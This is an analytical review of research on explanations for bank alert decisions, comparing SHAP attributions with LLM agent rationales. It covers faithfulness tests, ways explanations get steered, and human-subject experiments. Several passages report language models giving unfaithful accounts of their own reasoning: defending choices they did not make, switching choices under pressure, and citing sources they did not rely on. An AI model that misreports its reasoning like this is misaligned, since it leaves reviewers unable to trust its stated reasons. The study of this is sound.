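SHAP can explain a language model's own score if every case is a row in a table with the same columns. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) applied SHAP to three small models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each model used 21 facts about the loan and the borrower to estimate the probability that the borrower would repay. Computing SHAP values for 250 loans took about 440 model calls per loan, even with a method designed to reduce the number of calls. The researchers also asked each model whether each feature made repayment more or less likely.

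In all three models' answers, a high debt-to-income ratio counted against a borrower. The SHAP values agreed with this for Llama and Qwen, but for Gemma they became positive at high ratios, as if heavy debts counted in the borrower's favour. For the loan's sub-grade, a risk rating from A1 to G5, the answers agreed with the SHAP values for all three models.

AlMarri and colleagues conclude that the models' explanations often fail to match their SHAP values. However, they examine only two features in detail, and only one of the six comparisons for those features shows a clear mismatch. Even that mismatch does not prove that Gemma misdescribed itself, because the question was about debt in general, not a particular loan, and the SHAP values were rough estimates from four random orderings of the features.

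Loan length was the third most important feature in an ordinary LightGBM score model trained on the same kind of loans, but it hardly affected Gemma's or Qwen's estimates. SHAP values from a bank's score model may therefore be a poor guide to what its agent relies on, even if the two receive the same facts.

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied the separate task of explaining another model's credit scores. Language models reliably reproduced the SHAP rankings under controlled prompts, but the explanations they produced on their own agreed with those rankings only to a limited extent. This is a reason not to let an agent guess why the score model raised an alert.

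### Gaps that look suspicious

Deleting an item can also make a file look unnatural. An agent that finds no figure for expected turnover might escalate because a careful bank should have one, or because the bank's policy requires a complete file. The 16 escalations would then be a reaction to the missing figure, and its size might never have mattered.

The bank could check this by blanking another required field that has nothing to do with the alert. If the agent escalates just as often, it is probably reacting to gaps. A better test is to replace the turnover figure and run the agent twice, once with a turnover that the deposits fit and once with one that they far exceed. If the agent closes the alert in the first case and escalates it in the second, it is comparing the deposits with the turnover.

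The new figure must fit the rest of the file. If the file listed an expected turnover of $20,000 a month but included a tax return showing $90,000, the agent might escalate because of the contradiction. SHAP has a similar problem when it runs a score model on combinations of feature values that no real customer could have.

### Agents that search again

An agent that gathers its own evidence can respond to a missing item by looking for something else. *AMLBench* (2026) describes an agent that traces money through cryptocurrency transactions. In each round, a language model chooses the next query based on the results of earlier queries, so removing one result can change every later step.

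If the restaurant's turnover were missing, the agent might look up the tax return, find the same figure and close the alert as before. Or it might investigate who received the money, find a shell company and escalate. The disposition would change in the second case because of evidence that wasn't in the original file.

The bank can prevent this by switching off the agent's tools and giving it the saved items, minus one. When Khan and Bhuyan (2026) compared search agents in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, they similarly gave every model the same five passages. Using the saved items is the better test of an existing rationale, because the rationale concerns evidence the agent had already collected. Letting the agent search again shows what the whole system would do if the bank's records lacked the item. A log of the agent's queries would help to distinguish a change in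 how it weighed the evidence from a change in what it found.

### Citing an item and depending on it

Banks often require an agent to cite the items that support its reasons. A citation is valid if the item exists and supports the statement, even if the disposition did not depend on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that names Berlin as the capital of Germany and cites a document that confirms it. The citation looks the same whether the model took the answer from the document or produced it from its training and then found a document that agreed.

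Khan and Bhuyan tested whether a model would change its citation if they copied four words from its answer into a passage it hadn't cited. They then asked the question again with the original source still available. On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the model moved its citation to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of the statements tested. In one case it correctly named the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film, but switched its citation from an article about him to the plot of a Batman cartoon. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers did no better overall.

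Their experiment also shows why a test needs unedited cases for comparison. In another version, they added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage 100% of the time before the change and 79% to 90% of the time after it. Without the first figure, the second could be mistaken for evidence that the added words caused the citations.

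In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge whether claims were true and cite the sentences that supported their verdicts. The models could also answer that there was not enough information. After each verdict, the researchers removed the sentences the model had just cited and asked it to judge the claim again, for four rounds in all.

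On claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the first removal and 22% after the fourth. On scientific claims, it kept 37% after the first and 1% after the fourth. Other sentences that supported the same verdict could explain much of the accuracy that remained after the first removal. The accuracy that remained after all four is more likely to come from memory, since facts from Wikipedia are common in training data. An agent can't have memorised the restaurant's turnover, but it learned in training that restaurants take cash, and it can use that knowledge whichever item it cites.

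Training also affects this. Llama 3.1 8B kept 56% of its accuracy on the Wikipedia claims after the first removal. It kept 89% after Deng and colleagues trained it further on claims with complete evidence, where "not enough information" was never the right answer. When they added cases where it was, the figure fell to 1%, while accuracy on complete evidence stayed almost the same. Similarly, a bank that trains an agent only on old alerts with complete files might end up with one that closes alerts no matter what is missing.

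### A removal score for synthetic alerts

Torres and colleagues built citations and removal tests into their system for alerts. They evaluated it mainly on a public set of 20,000 synthetic alerts, generated by a statistical model fitted to data from a real bank, Spar Nord. They also used a simulator that plants known laundering patterns among ordinary transactions.

Every item in an alert's file has an identifier. The language model must cite at least one item in each paragraph of its rationale and separate supporting evidence from contradictory or missing evidence. If the output cites an item that doesn't exist, or gives an amount or date that conflicts with the evidence, an automatic verifier sends it back for correction.

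The system then performs counterfactual checks. The language model uses the reasons in the rationale to propose small changes to the alert, such as removing a suspicious payment. A set of rules or a simple scoring model checks whether each change should affect the alert's risk. The language model then judges the altered alert, and the system checks whether the model's reasons and citations fit the new facts. Other checks remove or replace an item that the model cited.

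Torres and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler ones:

| Measure | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With retrieved evidence and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations of items that exist | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Sentences supported by the cited items | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Removal score | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Quality of escalations (F1) | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

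(F1 combines the share of escalations that were right with the share of suspicious alerts that the system escalated.)

With retrieved evidence (middle column), 96% of the citations pointed to real items, but the removal score was only 0.57. A valid citation therefore doesn't show that the decision depended on the cited evidence, and a bank that checked only the citations would have found little wrong with this system.

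The removal score is hard to interpret. The researchers removed a "critical" item that the model had cited, then checked whether the model stopped citing it and adjusted its "rationale/decision in the expected direction". They don't explain how they combined these two results into one score, or whether a new rationale for the same disposition counts as a success.

A model can easily stop citing a deleted item, because the item's identifier is no longer in the file and the verifier is meant to reject any citation of it. The model can therefore score well even if its disposition hardly depends on the item. Without the trade description, for example, the restaurant's agent might stop citing it in all 20 runs and write instead that the deposits are regular. It would pass the first part of the measure, and perhaps the second, while still closing the alert in 18 of those runs.

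The measure also covers only items that the model cited. The agent never mentioned the expected turnover, so the test would never remove it. A bank using this score would therefore miss the most important omission in the agent's rationale about the restaurant.

The comparison between the three systems also has problems. The language model alone received a summary and some transactions but no retrieved items, so it isn't clear what the researchers removed to get its score of 0.39. Part of the full system's lead comes from its design, because its answers had already gone through the same kind of checks as the final test. The paper doesn't name the models or report the number of reruns or margins of error, so readers can't judge how much of the rise from 0.57 to 0.76 might be due to chance.

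A clearer score would measure how much the closure rate changes when each item of evidence is removed, whether or not the agent cited it. To limit the cost, Torres and colleagues suggest running the full set of checks only on the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts, with one or two counterfactuals for each. A bank that follows this advice should also check a random sample of closed alerts, because alerts that the agent wrongly treats as safe may otherwise never be checked.

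## How each explanation can be steered

A bank can change an explanation without changing the score or the disposition, and often it doesn't intend to mislead. Someone has to choose a reference population for SHAP and write the agent's instructions, and different reasonable choices can produce very different explanations of the same alert.

### Comparing the restaurant with other new accounts

The restaurant's SHAP values came from comparing it with a customer who had none of the three features. Suppose the bank instead compares the restaurant with other new accounts, perhaps because a separate team reviews new customers. The reference customer now has N and scores 15, which leaves 65 points to divide between the features. Both customers have N, so N gets 0. P raises the score by 45 if it is added before C and by 55 if it is added after, so P gets the average, 50. C adds 10 or 20, so C gets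 15.

The same calculation works for any other reference customer:

| Reference customer | Starting score | P | N | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has none of the features | 10 | 36.7 | 19.2 | 14.2 | 70 |
| Has a new account (N) | 15 | 50 | 0 | 15 | 65 |
| Makes similar cash deposits (C) | 20 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Passes money straight through (P) | 30 | 0 | 32.5 | 17.5 | 50 |
| Has P and N, like many money mules | 60 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

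The restaurant scores 80 and sets off an alert in every row, but each row is a correct answer to a different question. The second row explains why the restaurant scores higher than other new accounts. An analyst who sees a zero beside the account's newness will probably conclude that it didn't matter, even though the restaurant would have scored only 45 with an old account. The last row is worse because it attributes everything to the cash deposits, the only feature that wasn't needed to set off the alert.

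A bank could do this unintentionally. If SHAP draws its reference customers at random from a population, each feature's value is the average of its values against the individual reference customers. Suppose 80% of the population have only N and the rest have none of the features. N's value is then a fifth of 19.2, or 3.8 points. At a fast-growing online bank, account newness could therefore shrink in the explanations even though the score model hasn't changed.

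Real models are sensitive to this choice too. Psychoula and colleagues explained one card transaction twice, first against normal transactions only and then against fraudulent ones only. The explanations changed more for random forests, boosted trees and neural networks than for simpler models such as logistic regression. The researchers found no obvious reference point for fraud detection, so a bank has to pick one and tell the reader which.

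### Rounded values, groups and short lists

Banks often sort a continuous feature into bands before explaining a score, since "account under six months old" is easier to read than "account 143 days old". This can move the feature far down the ranking of reasons. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) showed this in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, using a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. For one person, sorting ages into 12 equal bands moved age from the most important feature to the fifth, although the model and its prediction stayed the same. A list of the top four reasons would therefore have left age out. Combining two racial groups into one category could similarly reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. A bank that merges countries into regions could hide its model's reliance on nationality in the same way.

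Hwang, Bell and colleagues found that when age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five places. Rankings don't always move this much. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, sorted ages into three, five or ten bands and explained a fixed model's predictions for 120 people. Depending on the bands, 45% to 94% of people had a large change in age's SHAP value (bigger than 95% of the changes from rerunning SHAP alone) without any change in their predicted class. But the order of the features hardly changed, and the top three usually stayed the same.

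Patel also points out that banding changes what SHAP explains. With three equal bands, the model received an age of 29.2 for everyone under 41.3, so the SHAP values explained its output for slightly altered data. A bank can avoid this by computing SHAP values on the exact inputs that produced the score and rounding them only for display. Patel cites research showing that people can deliberately build models that yield misleading attributions.

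Grouping features helps when many of them overlap, but the choice of groups can hide large contributions that offset each other. Suppose a model adds 19 points because an account is new and subtracts 18 because its owner has banked there for ten years. If the bank puts both under "relationship with the bank", the explanation shows only 1 point, and the analyst sees neither factor.

The bank can also calculate a group's value in two ways, by adding up its members' SHAP values or by treating the group as a single player in Shapley's formula. *groupShapley* (2021) shows that the results generally differ. If the bank groups the restaurant's N and C, adding their values gives the group 33.3 points and P 36.7, while treating them as one player gives the group 32.5 and P 37.5. The gap is small here, but anyone reproducing the figures would need to know which method the bank used.

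The length of the list also matters. With the original reference customer, a two-item list shows P and N, which were enough to set off the alert. Using new accounts as the reference changes the list to P and C, which were not enough to set it off.

### Running SHAP again

A bank that estimates SHAP values by sampling can get a different explanation just by repeating the calculation. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained each prediction five times with the same model, drawing 100 new reference customers each time. In a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the feature that mattered most to a neural network's prediction differed in 42.9% of the comparisons between two runs. On two smaller datasets, the top feature stayed the same in about 96% to 97% of runs.

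Using a fixed summary of the population, a few typical customers, greatly reduced this variation. But the top three features often differed from those found using the full population, because SHAP measures each feature's contribution relative to the reference population, and the summary is a different one.

These results don't apply to exact calculations with a fixed reference population. But where a bank uses sampling, someone who dislikes the first list of reasons can rerun SHAP or switch to LIME, which may well give a different list. Patel reports that LIME varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP between repeated runs, so rerunning it gives more varied lists to choose from.

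### What the agent is asked to write

A bank can steer an agent's rationale more directly, by asking for a certain kind of reason. In *LEX-EC* (Harbison and Goel, 2026), GPT-4o-mini read 226 students' self-introductions, judged whether each writer was extraverted and gave its reasons. When the instructions simply asked for reasons, 50.0% of the explanations relied on the student's language and style. That share rose to 67.7% when the instructions told the model to prioritise such evidence, while the share that mentioned the student's interests or background fell from 50.0% to 31.9%.

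Only one person classified the explanations, and the new instruction may have changed some judgements as well as the reasons. Still, the type of reason didn't reliably separate correct judgements from wrong ones, so more linguistic explanations didn't indicate more accurate judgements.

A bank could get the same effect by telling its agent to explain each closure "with reference to the customer's line of business". The restaurant's rationale will then be about cash and restaurants, whatever led the agent to close the alert. A required template goes further, because if the form has a box for "factors that explain the activity", the agent will put something in it. Kalyvas and colleagues likewise blame the prompt's structure for the drop in faithfulness when models had to name their evidence first.

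Changing the request can also change the decision. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) had language models choose between gambles. Asking for a one-sentence explanation made most of the conversational models choose more like a textbook rational agent, but asking for a full mathematical explanation often undid some of the improvement. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), models that reasoned before deciding a moral dilemma appealed more to duties and rules, while models that decided first appealed more to consequences afterwards. Those that reasoned first also chose to save the larger group more often. A bank that edits its template should therefore rerun old alerts to see whether the dispositions change.

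### Defending a decision already made

Sometimes people ask the agent to justify a disposition that has already been made. For example, an analyst might close the restaurant's alert and then have the agent write the justification. The agent will usually comply. This is harmless if the record names the analyst as the person who decided, but misleading if the text is filed as the agent's own reasons for a disposition.

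Models readily explain choices that were made at random. In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), a model had to choose among ten options, and its choice was not determined until the next token was randomly sampled. After the researchers put that choice into the conversation, the model's later preference matched it about 99% of the time, and its explanations fit it too.

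Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether models would defend a choice they had not made. Fifteen models compared two chatbot replies, picked one and gave reasons. Wu then calmly told them they had picked the other and asked them to explain why it was better. Nine models almost never accepted the false claim, and the other six did so in 4% to 33% of trials. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first called one reply "unhelpful and repetitive". When told it had preferred that reply, the model described the same reply as "focused, clear, and relevant".

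Four of the fifteen models accepted the false account significantly more often when their first answer gave a choice without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 51.7% of trials, up from 1.5%. Six models still noticed almost every switch, and one accepted the false account less often. This suggests that some models notice the switch by rereading their own earlier text. If a bank gives a fresh copy of the agent only the file and the disposition, the copy has no earlier text to check the disposition against.

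Openly pressing a model to change its choice was much more effective than calmly misstating what it had chosen. When Wu stated the choice correctly but pressed for a different one, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. An analyst who writes "surely this is just a busy restaurant?" may therefore get both a new disposition and a confident argument for it.

Even without pressure, a model can produce fluent arguments for two answers that can't both be right. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, gave models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions. In one pair, the first question was whether a river in India was south of a salt flat in Argentina, and the second was whether the salt flat was south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. It usually answered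 no to the second as well, on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The share of pairs with this kind of contradiction ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. All of these models are now old. Some contradictions may also have arisen because different wording led the model to recall different facts, which should matter less when an alert file supplies the facts. A bank can test its own agent with little effort by asking whether the activity in a file fits an honest restaurant and, separately, whether the same activity is suspicious.

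### Drafts that nobody keeps

A reviewer who finds a rationale unconvincing can ask for another. Suppose the reviewer would accept 30% of the rationales the agent might write for closing the restaurant's alert. With up to five independent drafts, the reviewer has a 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83%, chance of getting an acceptable one. The disposition and the evidence are the same for every draft, so passing the review mostly reflects repeated requests.

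This process can filter out the most faithful rationales. Suppose again that the agent closed the alert because of the spring note, and that three drafts in ten mention it. The reviewer finds those three weak and rejects them, so no rationale in the file mentions the note. The reviewer was right to object, but the objection should have led to a review of the decision to close the alert instead of a new rationale.

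Hardly any of this research measures how much rationales for the same alert vary between runs. The closest evidence concerns the steps before the rationale. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran agents repeatedly on 50 invented compliance alerts. The six agents that used tools gave the same disposition in every run for 68% to 100% of the alerts they handled, depending on the agent. Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 82% of its alerts, but called its tools in the same order for only 44%.

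These percentages depend on the number of runs. An agent that closes an alert 90% of the time and escalates it otherwise has a 73% chance of giving the same disposition three times in a row, but only a 43% chance of doing so eight times in a row. Some of the agents ran three times per alert and others eight, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against treating a single run as definitive evidence, but an alert's file usually holds only one rationale.

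### Repeating the explanation

A second party can recompute SHAP values exactly if the bank keeps the score model, the customer's feature values, the reference customers, the definition of an absent feature, the scale, and any grouping. If the bank estimates the values by sampling, it should also save the combinations it sampled. A random seed may not be enough. Hwang, Lee and colleagues found that the seed did not control all the randomness in their KernelSHAP runs.

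Reproducing the bank's numbers proves only that the bank followed its recorded method. But with the same materials, the second party can also try another reference population, which changes N's value from 0 to 19.2. The bank can make steering harder by fixing one configuration for all alerts in advance and logging every change to it.

An agent's run is much harder to repeat. Khatchadourian lists what must stay the same in a rerun, including the case, the model, the prompt, the tools and the data they return, the stopping rule, and the software that reads the disposition from the agent's text. The bank also needs a record of the settings it sent to the model. In Khatchadourian's tests, the logs for the Claude models recorded a temperature of zero, which minimises randomness, but the requests had not set a temperature.

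The model may no longer be available when someone asks about its rationale. Harbison and Goel note that companies often revise their hosted models and may withdraw older versions. *Evidence-Driven Decision Support for AI Model Selection in Research Software Engineering* (2025) concludes that nobody can guarantee full reproduction without the exact model used at the time. A bank could keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights, but it would still need many reruns to learn which reasons the agent usually gives, and none of them would recover the random draw that produced the original text.

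Steering may be easier to limit before the agent decides. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) studied language models that judged pairs of summaries. The researchers labelled each summary with the kind of system that wrote it, sometimes swapped the labels, and measured how far the model's explanation shifted when its verdict stayed the same. The labels had a substantial effect, but it shrank markedly when the model had to write notes citing the source text and then score the summaries from those notes alone, without editing them.

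For each alert, the agent would first write its evidence notes, and a separate step would then choose the disposition from those notes alone. The spring note could then affect the disposition only through what the evidence notes contain. The agent might still select evidence to suit a disposition it was already leaning towards, so the bank would need to check what the evidence notes omit.

The kinds of steering differ in what they leave behind:

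| What someone changed | Where a trace remains |
|---|---|
| The reference population | The starting score (15 instead of 10) and the saved reference customers |
| The groups or the length of the list | The full table of SHAP values, if the bank keeps it |
| The SHAP run or the explanation method | A log of every run, or a departure from the configuration fixed in advance |
| The agent's instructions or template | The saved prompt and its earlier versions |
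| Who made the decision being justified | The full conversation, including the analyst's messages |
| The number of drafts | The discarded drafts, if the bank keeps them |

Regenerating a rationale is the easiest of these methods to hide, because a fifth draft looks like a first and nobody can recompute the earlier four. Saving every draft takes very little storage, and an alert that needed five drafts would be a good one to reopen.

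## Whether explanations improve analysts' decisions

In controlled experiments, showing people feature attributions such as SHAP values has not reliably made their decisions more accurate than showing them the score alone, although it has often made them more confident. There is less evidence about written rationales. None of the experiments described here used money-laundering alerts. The closest ones involved doctors, and they suggest that written rationales can make people more likely to accept wrong advice.

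### Students reviewing alerts with SHAP

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) reports two experiments with 159 participants. The participants were mostly students and the alerts were unrelated to banking, although van Ipenburg worked at the Dutch bank Rabobank.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates reviewed a model's predictions that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each prediction counted as an alert, and the students decided whether it was right. They judged ten alerts from five facts about the person and the model's confidence score, then judged each one again with its SHAP values. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it, and a further test indicated that the true difference was smaller than five percentage points. In a separate round, the students reported about the same mental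 effort with SHAP as without it.

In the second experiment, 57 participants, mainly graduate students, saw each alert only once, either with or without SHAP values, so they had no earlier answer to be reluctant to change. The alerts concerned pupils' mathematics grades. SHAP again made no significant difference, but the result was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable benefit or harm.

SHAP values did change what people wrote about. When writing about one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw that the number of absences had a large SHAP value mentioned it, compared with 2 of the 20 who saw no SHAP values. SHAP values might similarly lead an analyst to spend time on the restaurant's cash deposits, although the alert didn't depend on them.

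### Three fraud analysts at an online retailer

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations with three professional fraud analysts instead of students, using real purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves low-risk purchases and blocks high-risk ones, and analysts review the rest. The researchers tested SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, a simpler attribution method for tree models. Each explanation listed six features.

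| What the analysts saw | Correct decisions | Seconds per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 62% | 60 |
| Data and score | 51% | 45 |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 50 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 43 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 46 |

Half of the purchases were fraudulent, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The score made the analysts faster but apparently less accurate. Adding explanations seemed to restore most of the lost accuracy, but none of the explanations was significantly better than the score alone. SHAP's advantage of nine percentage points has a margin of error of about nine points.

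The analysts found LIME less helpful than the other two methods for working quickly, possibly because its explanations were repetitive. One feature appeared in 90% of LIME's explanations, while TreeInterpreter's most common feature appeared in 45%.

In the analysts' normal work, unlike in the experiment, only about 15% of the purchases they review are fraudulent, and some mistakes cost the retailer much more than others.

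### The same analysts at the real fraud rate

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts, using purchases the analysts had not seen. They wrongly describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but their own design is much better. They used the real fraud rate, let analysts escalate a purchase to a senior colleague, and included 500 purchases in each condition. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing features picked at random and the other listing irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

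The researchers measured mistakes in money. Letting through a fraudulent $100 purchase counts as a $300 loss, because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud. Blocking an honest $100 purchase counts as an $80 loss: $50 for an even chance of losing the sale, and $30 for a 10% chance of losing a customer whose future purchases are worth $300. The revenue lost is the total of these losses as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned.

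| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds | Fraud caught | Honest purchases blocked | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 | 49% | 19% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 49% | 12% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 | 38% | 11% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 | 41% | 12% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 | 39% | 8% | 2.6% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 | 39% | 10% | 1.2% |
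| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 30% | 10% | 1.6% |

The score saved time, but no explanation reduced the revenue lost. The real explanations did no better than the fake ones, so whether an explanation was faithful apparently made little difference to the analysts' decisions.

Ordinary accuracy would have been a poor measure here. Approving every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, but it would catch no fraud. If honest and fraudulent purchases were the same size, it would also lose about 13% of the possible revenue, more than the analysts lost.

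About 6 of the extra 16 seconds with TreeSHAP come from a ten-minute penalty added to the times for each escalation. The penalty accounts for about 19 of the 67 seconds with TreeSHAP and 13 of the 51 with the score alone, so the analysts' own work took about 10 seconds longer. They also saw TreeSHAP before the other explanations and the fake ones last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations as the experiment went on.

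More worryingly, analysts caught about 40% of frauds with real explanations, down from 49% with the score alone. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so the drop could be due to chance. But analysts also blocked significantly fewer purchases when they saw TreeSHAP or LIME explanations. A larger experiment should test whether explanations make analysts too lenient.

In interviews reported in the Amarasinghe and colleagues preprint, one analyst described ignoring explanations that made no sense, and another described carefully checking explanations against the data. Because the experiment had only three analysts, one person's habits could affect the results a lot. The analysts also received no feedback on their mistakes during the experiment, so they had little chance to learn when an explanation was worth reading.

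### Reasons for a score and evidence of fraud

Explanations may have failed to improve decisions because an explanation of a score adds no new facts about the customer. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the retailer's explanations contained clues to fraud that the analysts had missed. They replaced the analysts with machine-learning models, which learned from 1,000 purchases and then judged 500 others. Some models received explanations as well as the purchase data and the score.

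The models lost 7.1% of the possible revenue with TreeInterpreter, 8.1% with TreeSHAP, 10.3% with LIME and 9.7% with no explanation. These differences were within the margin of error, so there is no sign that the analysts overlooked a strong clue. However, models trained on only 1,000 purchases could have missed a weak one.

The restaurant's SHAP values likewise cover only facts the analyst can already see, and they don't show whether the owner has an honest reason for moving the money so quickly. An attribution may still help by pointing to a fact the analyst might overlook, or by revealing that the score is based on something irrelevant. The experiments suggest that these benefits were too small or too rare to improve the analysts' results.

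### Eight versions of SHAP in 3,735 reviews

In 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether a different version of Shapley values would help. Their 37 participants made 3,735 decisions about card fraud, credit, income and risks in pregnancy. Each participant reviewed some cases with only the score and others with one of eight versions of Shapley values. The explanations consisted of a bar chart of the four largest contributions and short written reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". Only five participants were professional fraud analysts.

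The researchers report their results as odds ratios. The odds of a correct decision are the number of correct decisions divided by the number of wrong ones. An odds ratio divides the odds with an explanation by the odds without one, so a ratio of 1 means the explanation made no difference.

The odds ratios for accuracy ranged from 0.76 to 1.19, and none differed significantly from 1. If people are right 75% of the time without an explanation (odds of 3), a ratio of 1.19 would raise their accuracy to 78%, and 0.76 would lower it to 70%. But the estimates are imprecise. For the version with the best result, the data are compatible with an accuracy anywhere from 71% to 84%, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful improvement.

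Three versions clearly raised confidence, with odds ratios of 1.49, 1.55 and 1.58. The conditional version, which can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, had the largest effect. If people were strongly confident in 40% of their decisions without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to 51%.

People's accuracy depended much more on the score. When the score was further from the truth, the odds of a correct decision fell sharply (odds ratio 0.19). This suggests people tended to follow the score even when it was wrong, but it could also mean that cases hard for a model are hard for people too.

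The usual tests of explanations did not predict which explanations people would find clear or which would make them confident. Explanations that used a baseline of zeros did best on the test that removed the top features, but people found them the least clear. Their odds ratio for clarity was 0.57 relative to the average explanation. If people called the average explanation clear 70% of the time, they would call these clear 57% of the time.

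Faithfulness tests help developers look for faults in a model, but a bank can't use them to predict how its analysts will react to explanations.

### Confidence and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output too much weight, for example by accepting it when other evidence shows it is wrong. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues consider higher confidence without higher accuracy a serious warning sign of this bias. This is only indirect evidence, because people can become more confident without accepting more wrong answers.

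The retailer's analysts were sure of their decisions 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. Yet they did not escalate significantly fewer purchases when they had explanations. They rated the fake explanations as poor information but performed about as well with them as with the real ones, so their ratings were a poor guide to how an explanation affected their work.

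*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports a pilot experiment on lending that measured automation bias more directly. Participants followed 62.0% of wrong recommendations when they saw no explanations and 62.5% when they saw feature-based ones. Feature attributions may therefore affect how people feel about their decisions more than what they decide.

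Confidence could matter more in a money-laundering investigation than in the fraud experiments, because the analyst also decides when to stop gathering evidence. An analyst who feels sure after reading the SHAP values might close the restaurant's alert without finding out who received the money. Analysts in the fraud experiments could escalate a purchase but had little opportunity to gather more evidence themselves.

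### Written reasons and wrong advice

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested written explanations with 85 doctors and medical students. Each person examined 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone, with a short written explanation, with a heat map of the areas that influenced the system, or with both. The system wrote the explanation after choosing its diagnosis, much as an agent may write its rationale after choosing a disposition.

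The participants liked the text explanations best, but these didn't make them more accurate overall. When the advice was wrong, they were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Reading the text also raised the average time per X-ray from 36.0 seconds to 42.8.

Texts that contained mostly correct information did the most harm when the advice was wrong, making people 10.1% more likely to agree with it than if they had seen no explanation. The rationale for closing the restaurant's alert could mislead in the same way. Restaurants do take cash, and an analyst who confirms this may become more willing to accept a wrong closure.

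In the X-ray experiment, the heat map and the text together were sometimes better than either alone. This isn't a good argument for putting SHAP values beside an agent's rationale, because the heat map and the text explained the same advice, whereas SHAP values and a rationale concern different outputs.

Evidence from a newer language model is more favourable. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw the model's answers with cited sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

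This shows that an assistant can be very useful, but not that its citations caused the improvement. The physicians never saw an answer without citations, so the answers alone might have produced all of it.

The citations may also have made wrong answers more persuasive. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians themselves judged whether the citations supported the model's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it.

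*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from written explanations, a rise of 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points in the share of cases in which people followed correct advice or rejected wrong advice. The explanations didn't help people reject wrong advice, which they did 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference well within chance. The benefit therefore came from people following correct advice more often.

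Readers may also judge reasoning by its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when its reasoning contained mistakes. Those who agreed more also noticed fewer of the mistakes. An analyst who has closed hundreds of false alarms and expects another will probably agree with a recommendation to close the alert before reading the reasons, and could then miss mistakes in them.

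### Studies closer to alert review

*Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 18 sources on language models for detecting and investigating fraud. Only three included evidence from people who use such systems. Most of the 18 measured the models' performance on stored data, which doesn't show what an analyst would do after reading the models' reasons. The OCBC analysts' feedback in *Detection, Attribution, Narration* records only their impressions, so it doesn't fill this gap.

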